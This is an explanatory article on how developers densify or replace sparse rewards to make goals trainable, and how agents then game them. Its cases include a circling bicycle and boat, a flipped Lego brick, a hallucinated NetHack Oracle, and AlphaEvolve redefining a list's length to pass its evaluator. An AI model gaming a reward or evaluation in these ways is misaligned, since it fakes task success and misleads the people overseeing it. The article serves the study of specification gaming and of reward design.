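# How making hard objectives trainable can lead to specification gaming

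## Why a reachable goal can give an agent nothing to learn from

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written without achieving what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 examples from artificial agents. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

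Such mismatches can arise when a goal that an agent could reach gives it almost nothing to learn from during training. Developers then change the objective to make it easier to learn, and the agent sometimes maximises the changed objective without doing the task.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away counts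 for about 0.37. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return.

The same scheme applies to training language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Often, a program gives the reward only once, at the end, after comparing the answer with an answer key or running a set of tests.

This procedure does not take into account what the designer wants. The intended objective, which is success at the real task, is therefore distinct from the training reward, which is the number the algorithm maximises. The flipped block results from a fault in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is a good sign for someone who only builds learning algorithms, since the agent found a way to achieve the objective it was given.

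The training reward that best matches the intended goal is often the simplest one, which gives a point if the agent completes the task and nothing otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward. An agent can hardly cheat it if the check for completion is sound, but algorithms learn from differences between scores, and most attempts earn the same score. A task is unlearnable in practice when a solution exists but the algorithm does not find it with the experience available.

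### The combination lock

Suppose a lock has N steps, each with two buttons, one of which is correct. The lock opens, and the agent gets a reward of 1, only after N correct presses in a row. An agent that presses at random succeeds with probability 2^−N, which is one attempt in 1,024 for N = 10 and about one in a million for N = 20. For N = 50, an agent that knew the combination could open the lock in fifty presses, but one making a million random attempts a second would take about 36 years on average.

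The lock is hard because all failures look alike. An attempt that goes wrong at the last button earns the same zero as one that goes wrong at the first, so a random searcher has learned nothing after a million failures. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the lock to show that random exploration can be "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal".

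Whether a goal is unlearnable in practice depends on the algorithm and its budget. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) presented the lock puzzle as a grid called deep sea, in which a random policy reaches the far corner with probability (1/2)^N, and *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made the grid a standard test. Algorithms that deliberately head for places they know little about, even when these are many steps away, can learn to solve the puzzle in a number of attempts that grows polynomially with N. For instance, an agent that can observe how far it has got can return to the furthest point and try the other button there.

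### Groups in which every attempt fails

Language models usually learn by a less deliberate method. They sample attempts from their own current policy, and so depend on already succeeding now and then. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say 16.
2. A checking program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
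3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.)
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If one of the 16 attempts is right, the average reward is 0.0625. The right attempt then has an advantage of 0.9375 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.0625, so the model moves towards the right answer. If all 16 are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives the formula for the update, which multiplies each token's contribution by the advantage. The update is therefore zero, even if some of the attempts contained only one mistake.

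How often this happens depends on the success rate p. If attempts are independent, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)^16:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 0.3% |

The values in the last three rows come from *I-SDPO* (2026), and the others are calculated with the same formula. At a success rate of 0.1%, about one group in 63 contains anything to learn from. Larger groups help, but an even chance of at least one success per group would require 693 attempts at each problem. If the success rate is exactly zero, no group is large enough. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with success rates at or very close to zero the dead zone.

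A model can earn no reward on a large share of its training problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured this share for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the share was 45.6% before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%, and a model with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better there. The paper notes that many training runs include a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. This penalty can still change the model when all its attempts at a problem fail, but that change doesn't come from the reward.

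*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of all-failure problems and a model's relative performance across checkpoints. This fits the account above but does not establish it, because a weaker model will fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

### A learnable task that stayed at zero

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) provides better evidence that the obstacle can lie in the learning rather than the task. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named tip, where the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced a correct path at the start, and its success rate stayed at zero under plain reinforcement learning.

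Three methods designed for sparse rewards also left the learner's success rate at zero. One gave finer credit to individual steps, one rewarded progress, and one encouraged varied attempts. Progress rewards credit a step that raises the estimated chance of success, and a program estimates that chance by finishing the attempt many times. If no continuation ever succeeds, the estimate is zero both before and after the step, so the supposedly dense reward is zero too. Prakash and Buvanesh then made the estimates with a stronger model that could solve the task 65% to 85% of the time. About half of the steps or more now received some reward, but the learner still solved nothing, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters.

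The model learned the hard graphs once they were mixed with an equal number of easier ones, which had five branches of five nodes. The algorithm and the all-or-nothing reward stayed the same, so the goal had been reachable all along. The choice of easier graphs mattered, because the habits the model learned from graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, did not carry over. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, and the experimenters had to write their own versions of several of the competing methods.

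### Training a model to repair software

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes the same difficulty in a task people care about, fixing software bugs. It reports training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects. A repair counts as successful if the project's tests pass. The model issued commands in a sealed environment, and the first version of the reward was faithful to the success criterion, giving 1 if the tests passed and 0 if not.

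That run collapsed within about 30 updates. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma then made a series of fixes, mostly to the algorithm. In the fourth version, he also added rewards for things such as running commands, producing output and producing a diff (a record of code edits). These rewards eliminated the all-zero groups, and the sixth version ran stably for 146 steps.

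The agent did not learn. Its average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The final 0.181 is an average of the altered reward, not the share of bugs repaired.

Verma says the added bonuses "rewarded looking busy, not fixing the bug". His results only partly support this. The bonuses did not lead to repairs, but if the model had learned to collect them, its reward should have risen, and it drifted slightly down instead. He also blames the model's size, the small number of tasks and the use of a single final score for an attempt of about ten turns, but his runs cannot show how much each cause contributed. The evidence is one author's report on his own experiments, and it is slightly inconsistent about the data, since a later chapter names SWE-Gym, another collection of software tasks, instead of SWE-bench.

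### Why counting rewards is not enough

A task can become harder even as its rewards become less rare, as Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) show in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They define reward density as the share of possible moves that earn a reward. On a small map, 3 of 101 moves led to the exit. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the density from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, and let an agent wander at random. The agent reached the exit less often as the density rose. Because the density changed so little, the result is a counterexample and not a measurement of how much density usually matters.

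Molinghen and Lenaerts also tested a cooperative puzzle in which agents must block laser beams so that their teammates can pass. Agents earn points for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but none for blocking or crossing a beam. Five algorithms failed to complete the puzzle, including two designed to discover subgoals. All five succeeded when each agent was rewarded for its first crossing of each laser. On a smaller map, the researchers delayed this reward by zero to four steps while holding the density of rewards constant, and agents learned better with shorter delays. These results suggest that a necessary step that earns nothing is an obstacle even when other rewards are plentiful, and that a well-placed reward can remove it. The researchers added the crossing rewards through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, a guarantee that many intermediate rewards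 lack.

### What a developer can do

A developer whose agent receives no reward can respond in several ways. The most direct is to densify the reward, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps or partial results so that more attempts receive a signal. This is called reward shaping when the added rewards serve as guidance on top of the task's own reward. The developer can also replace the intended objective with a proxy reward, an easier measure that usually correlates with it. A third option is to relax the task by weakening a requirement, penalty or check so that more behaviour counts as acceptable. This is especially tempting for certain logical requirements that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn.

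The remaining way is to keep the objective and change the training. Prakash and Buvanesh did this with their easier graphs. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does it by giving the model the start of a known solution to finish, and adjusting the length of that start so that the model succeeds at a chosen rate. The check on the final answer does not change.

These methods can also be combined. Agrawal and colleagues use a second model to score each step of the reasoning, but only for groups in which every attempt has failed. In other groups, the reward comes from the checking program alone. They restrict the step scores because training directly on them raised the scores while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

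### What counts as a case

Not every instance of specification gaming bears on the question of trainability. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It exploited a flaw in the simulated physics, and nobody had put the flaw there to make walking easier to learn. An episode counts as a case of the problem at issue here only if it meets three conditions:

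- The faithful objective was untrainable, or the developers judged it to be.
- They altered it for that reason.
- The agent exploited the alteration, scoring well on what had changed without doing the task.

The words "or judged it to be" are needed because developers can misread a training run. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model that showed zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its training steps. He had already written the order to stop the run when he found that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. If he had changed the reward then, he would have risked specification gaming to fix a run that was working.

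His software-repair runs meet the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that they meet the last, since a reward that never rises is poor evidence that anyone is exploiting it. In the Lego-block example, the exploitation is plain, but Krakovna and colleagues do not say why the researchers chose to reward height. Published descriptions of a reward often omit the reasons for it, and what is known about how designers choose rewards comes largely from other kinds of evidence. An episode without a documented motive still shows gaming, but its connection to trainability is an inference and needs to be labelled as one.

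## How designers adjust rewards until the agent learns

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and then watched 30 people design a reward for a small puzzle. Their results partly support the claim that hard objectives push developers towards rewards that differ from what they want. Designers do change rewards to help agents learn, and many of the resulting rewards misstate the task. But the people in the experiment altered the reward even though the faithful one worked.

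### Trial and error

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Sutton and Barto, advises designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how. In practice, most designers work in a loop:

1. They write a reward, often a weighted sum of measurable quantities such as speed and distance to a target.
2. They train an agent on it for as long as they can afford.
3. They watch the agent or plot its scores.
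4. They adjust the reward and train again, until the behaviour satisfies them.

In the survey, 22 of the 24 practitioners (92%) had refined their most recent reward by trial and error, and 15 had shaped it. Thirteen had changed a reward to help an agent past an unsatisfactory plateau, almost twice as many as the seven who had changed one because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Eleven had responded to a plateau by changing the algorithm or its settings. Respondents could give several answers. The survey had no question about whether the reward changes made after a plateau later caused gaming.

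Designers who adjust a reward until the agent learns tend to choose rewards that are quick to learn from. Suppose an agent would master a task after ten million steps of training on a faithful reward, but would look competent after one million steps on a less faithful one. A designer who can run only two million steps per trial would see little progress with the first reward and a promising agent with the second, and would keep the second. Its flaw may appear only with longer training, or in situations the trial did not include.

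Adjusting the reward can also bring it back towards the intended objective, if the designer notices the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking was a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluation function scores them. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Users had to keep revising their evaluation functions to close such loopholes, even though a second model checked the set-up for common ones beforehand.

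### The Hungry Thirsty puzzle

Booth and colleagues ran their experiment on a puzzle called Hungry Thirsty, which Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid where walls block some moves. Food is in one corner and water in another, with the corners chosen at random for each training run. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The intended objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

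The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the sparse reward, which matches the intended objective, and the rewards of two participants, P25 and P23.

| State of the agent | Sparse reward | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

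The 30 participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. On average, they tried about four different rewards. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants used a shaped reward.

The researchers checked the submitted rewards using value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the rules of the puzzle instead of learning it by trial and error. They called a reward valid if this policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the sparse reward did. An invalid reward is therefore wrong even for an excellent learner. The share of participants with a valid reward was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

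The random layouts may have hidden some of these errors. If all placements are equally likely, a third of them put food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained three agents, the required minimum, then had a 30% chance of never seeing the hard case.

### Why P25's agent should drink forever

The best policy for P25's reward is to stay at the water, drink indefinitely, and never eat. A rough calculation shows why if we treat the task as a repeating cycle, ignore discounting, and assume that an agent that keeps drinking never becomes thirsty. Food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid. Once the agent reaches the food, it becomes thirsty again after ten steps on average.

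| Stage of the cycle | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole cycle | 29 | 0.09 on average | 2.65 |

An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step, more than three times what it would earn by fetching food if it always reached the food before getting thirsty. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9^9, or 39%. On the other trips, the agent has to turn back without eating. Counting those trips, fetching food earns about −0.08 per step. Yet fetching food is better by the intended objective, since an agent that does so eats about 45 meals in 200 steps, while one that stays at the water eats none.

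The distance matters because P25's reward subtracts a full point for every step of the walk back. At three steps, the shortest distance, fetching food yields about 0.32 per step, too close to 0.3 for such a rough calculation to show which is higher. We can check the method on P23's reward, which gives 0.5 per step for staying at the water, whereas fetching food yields about 0.62 at three steps and 0.39 at nine. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward is valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones.

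### Rating single states

P25 explained the numbers aloud, saying that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to avoid thirst than hunger. This is a reasonable ranking of single moments, since an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, and the rewards from a mildly good state that the agent can hold forever may add up to more than those from an excellent state that requires a long walk.

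Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants weighed states in this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. They call the habit myopic and consider it the main cause of invalid rewards. They base this on their interpretation of what participants said, and did not test whether teaching people to think about sums would improve their rewards. Awareness of the problem evidently did not always prevent it. P23 pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to collect points at the water, yet P23's reward in the table gives 0.5 for that state.

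### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce reward overfitting. A reward is overfit if it does better than another reward with one algorithm and its settings, but worse than that same reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. To see how much the settings matter, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the puzzle with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. The rewards' rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Under one reward, agents avoided hunger for about 6 steps per episode during training with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 with 0.8.

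The researchers then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, for example, a reward that participant P20 had dropped kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the one P20 submitted kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

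The 68% figure comes from a lenient test, in which a difference of four steps per 200-step episode with a single algorithm was enough to count. When the researchers averaged over all three algorithms, the share was 11 of 24 (46%). They also disregarded the algorithms and settings that participants had chosen. The test therefore shows that many final rewards worked poorly in other setups, but not that they were the best choice for the participant's own algorithm.

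### Habit as well as pressure

The objective in this experiment was learnable, so the experiment is weak evidence that designers alter objectives because they are unlearnable. Participants wrote 107 rewards that were valid in easy layouts, and of these, the plain sparse reward gave the best results with two of the four algorithms tested. P25's reward therefore fails the first condition for a case of the problem, unless P25 believed the sparse reward would not work, which nothing in the published account indicates. Participants seem to have shaped rewards partly out of habit.

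However, the session lasted only an hour, which created some pressure for speed. Training one agent with the more complex algorithms took between 3 and 11 minutes, and shaped rewards help many algorithms solve the puzzle faster. The results might differ for a project with months to spare, or for one whose sparse reward really does teach the agent nothing. The study also covers just one toy puzzle, and some of its "experts" may have qualified by passing a course.

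Designers still struggled in later studies where they could not test rewards by training agents. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards, taken from the earlier experiment or rescaled from it. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% when they also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of example behaviours matches a person's. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs of examples ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

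Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4 points, so this driver scores higher than a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The other five of the six possible comparisons match human preferences, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The five who saw only the returns of example landings adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of attempts. The six who had the alignment coefficient made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts. Because the groups were so small,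 the size of the gap is very uncertain. The first group's 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which implies that one of the five rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never.

No one in either study saw an agent fail to learn before settling on a reward, so pressure to make rewards trainable can't be the only reason designers choose poor ones. Low success in the landing task could mean that a reward misstated the goal, or that it stated the goal correctly but was too hard to learn from.

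### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to automate much of this loop. In Eureka, a language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, then writes a batch of rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each reward, keeps the one whose agent does best at the task, and gives the model training statistics to help it write a better batch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six such methods on simulated robot tasks, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. In one batch of eight rewards for pressing a button, the agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

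More rounds of revision generally improved the agents, with diminishing returns, but did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's hand-written ones. The researchers measured the gap using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the gap shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. This doesn't prove that the revised rewards drifted from the intended objective, because the hand-written rewards are also dense approximations of it.

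The agents' behaviour is more worrying. Two of the researchers rated video clips of trained agents, including 67 clips of simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of these earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. An agent meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The sample is small and the raters were not independent. But the researchers also wrote two humanoid controllers by hand, which hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much benchmark reward. The fault was therefore in the score that most of the methods use to choose among rewards, so a better search would not remove it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes the same point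 about Eureka, which refines rewards automatically but needs someone to define good performance.

Some methods replace that score with ratings from a model that is shown still frames from the agent's attempts. Here the ratings were least accurate for the best agents, differing from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The comparison also suggests that how much a reward needs tailoring depends on the learner. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers chose a modest algorithm because a stronger one solves several of those tasks "under almost any reasonable reward".

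## Rewards for intermediate progress in games and robotics

A common way to make a reward denser is to pay the agent for getting closer to the goal. For example, an agent riding a bicycle might earn points for moving towards its destination, or a robot arm for picking up the brick it is supposed to stack. Such rewards have produced some of the best-known stories of specification gaming. Not all of these stories meet the three conditions for the problem discussed here, because the developers did not always change the reward to make the goal trainable.

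Many of these stories began as anecdotes. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 such accounts in *AI Finds A Way* and noted that most circulate informally, as cautionary tales or jokes among researchers. People retell them because they are surprising, so they show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. They warned that this was harder than it might seem, because the agent had to solve both problems at once, and they turned to shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of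 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

Circling was rewarded because the agent could earn points for the same progress on every lap. Suppose it earned one point for each metre it moved towards the target and lost nothing for each metre it moved away. A lap with a radius of 30 metres around the start brings the bicycle 60 metres closer on one half and takes it 60 metres further away on the other, so it earns 60 points. Riding the 1,000 metres to the target earns 1,000 points, but only once. Ignoring discounting and any reward for arriving, the circling agent is ahead after 17 laps.

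Randløv and Alstrøm added the reward to help the agent learn, and the agent clearly exploited it. The remaining condition rests on their judgement that the combined task was hard. About twenty years later, other researchers used more advanced algorithms to train a single agent to balance and steer to a target without shaping. If the task was ever unlearnable in practice, it was only with the methods of the time.

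*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) retells a similar story about a soccer-playing robot. A player needs the ball to score, so the designers rewarded the robot for reaching it. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and touch it over and over. This is a weaker example than the bicycle because it is second-hand and the stated reason for the reward was that possession matters, not that the robot would struggle to learn from goals alone. The designers may well have had that concern too, since an untrained player rarely scores, but this is an inference.

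### The Lego brick

Krakovna and colleagues' description of the flipped Lego block did not make clear why the task used a reward that could be gamed. The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), explains the reason. A simulated robot arm with six joints and three fingers had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The reward that matched this goal was 1 at each step in which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise.

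Agents could learn to grasp a brick from an equally sparse reward, and they could learn to stack a brick that was already in the gripper. On the full task, they learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a successful stack. The researchers then tried paying for the stages in between:

| Reward per step | Result on the full task |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks only | No learning |
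| 0.25 for a lifted brick, 1 for stacked bricks | The arm learned to grasp, but slowly |
| 0.125 for fingers near the brick, 0.25 for a lifted brick, 1 for stacked bricks | The arm learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| The same stages, plus rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and the held brick neared its place | The arm learned to stack |

This eventually worked well, and a trained policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, but the researchers made several mistakes first. The arm received the 0.25 reward for lifting a brick whenever the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the researchers thought was possible only if the arm was holding it. One version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned this reward by turning the brick over. The flipped brick meets all three conditions: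 the faithful reward had failed in a direct test, the researchers added an intermediate reward for that reason, and the agent earned the added reward without doing what it was for. The researchers later trained agents on the sparse reward alone by starting attempts partway through a successful one, so the goal itself was reachable.

Popov and colleagues also describe agents that held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. To illustrate with invented timings, suppose 80 steps remain and placing the brick takes ten steps that earn no reward.

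- Holding on to the brick earns 80 × 0.25 = 20.
- Placing it successfully earns 70 × 1 = 70.
- If a failed attempt earns nothing more, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 20/70, or 29%, of the time.

Early in training, an agent that succeeds at stacking 5% of the time would earn 3.5 on average by trying. It earns more by holding on, so it gets no practice at stacking.

Stacking the bricks earns a reward of 1 per step and holding one earns 0.25, so stacking is still the best policy under the altered reward, but the agent does not find it. The same is true when the agent flips the brick. The bicycle's reward was worse because even a perfect learner would have kept circling.

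### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

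Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward. The game's makers may have meant the targets to guide players along the course, but the researchers who trained the agent did not add them. They used the game's own score because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI concludes that developers often settle for an imperfect proxy that is easy to measure because what they want is hard to capture. OpenAI does not report that anyone had tried a reward for finishing and found it too hard to learn from. The boat is a clear example of a gamed proxy reward, but it is not a case of an objective altered to make it trainable.

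### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon that the program generates afresh for each game. One standard task pays an agent 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level, and nothing before that. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, report that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Their own method, Motif, adds a dense reward based on a language model's opinions:

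1. The language model Llama 2 reads pairs of messages that the game has shown to players, and chooses the better one in each pair or declines to choose.
2. A smaller network learns from these choices to give every message a score.
3. During training, the agent earns the score of each message it sees, as long as the score is above a threshold. The reward shrinks each time the same message comes up again in that game.
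4. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores and the task's own reward.

With both rewards, agents completed the Oracle task in about 30% of attempts, but Dharna and colleagues describe how an agent could complete it without finding the Oracle. In NetHack, a character who has taken a hallucinogen sees creatures as other things. The agent sought out hallucinations, and the check for success accepted a hallucinated Oracle. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how often agents found the real one.

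The researchers made the reward denser because agents could not learn the faithful objective in practice. The agent then exploited the task's original check rather than the added rewards. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the added reward led to sensible play on its own but not when combined with the original reward. A flaw in a sparse reward can go unnoticed for years if no agent gets far enough to run into it, and this one surfaced only once the goal became learnable.

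The same experiments also show how much a dense reward can help. In two tasks that rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, while agents trained on Motif's reward alone made substantial progress. The Motif agents even earned a higher game score than agents trained to maximise it. The latter tended to hurry down into the dungeon before they were strong enough for the monsters there.

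### Why circling can pay more than arriving

The rewards for the bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat have the same fault. The agent can earn a reward for progress, undo the progress and earn the reward again. Reaching the goal ends the attempt or is rewarded only once, so the agent earns more in total by repeating the loop for long enough. The agent that drank forever in the Hungry Thirsty puzzle exploited a similar fault, but it did not have to move.

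In a small example, an agent starts ten steps from its goal. It earns a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and a bonus of 10 on arrival. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

- If the agent goes straight to the goal, its ten steps are worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56. The bonus arrives with the tenth step and is worth 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.14. The total is about 18.7.
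- If the agent circles forever, half of its steps bring it closer, so it earns 0.5 per step on average. This is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

The designer could raise the bonus. With these numbers, going straight to the goal beats endless circling once the bonus exceeds about 44. But the required bonus grows with the weight the agent gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, circling is worth 500 and the bonus has to exceed 494. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling is worth only 5, and the agent already does better by going straight to the goal. A designer who tests a reward with a low discount factor may therefore not see the loop until they raise the discount factor for a longer task.

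Without discounting, no finite reward for reaching the goal is large enough to make looping unprofitable. In Klassen's example, each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, so a step forward earns a net 2 points, while a step back still loses 1. Each trip forward and back gains 1 point, and an agent that repeats it long enough will earn more than it would from reaching the goal, however large that reward is.

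### Paying for the change in a score

Ng and colleagues proposed a remedy in 1999, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

So the agent gains roughly the rise in potential when it makes progress and loses roughly the same amount when it undoes that progress. The factor γ makes the discounted rewards and penalties cancel exactly.

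To see this, take an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γφ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Only γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀) is left. After T steps, the same cancellation leaves

γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

If the attempt never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the attempt ends in a final state whose potential is zero, the first term is exactly zero. In both cases, the extra rewards add up to −φ(s₀) whatever happens during the attempt, so their average is also −φ(s₀) when chance plays a part. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and a policy that was best remains best. The ranking of the other policies doesn't change either,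 as Klassen notes, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

In the example of the agent ten steps from its goal, let the potential be minus the number of steps that remain. It is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step towards the goal now earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. Stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. The returns of the two policies are as follows:

| Policy | Arrival bonus only | Bonus plus 1 per step closer | Bonus plus potential-based reward |
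|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The potential-based reward adds 10 to both policies' totals, so going straight to the goal still leads by 9.1. Even an agent that stands still ten steps from the goal earns 0.1 at every step, because 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. Over an endless attempt, these rewards add up to 10 after discounting. They don't create a loophole, because an agent that reaches the goal gets the same 10 plus the bonus.

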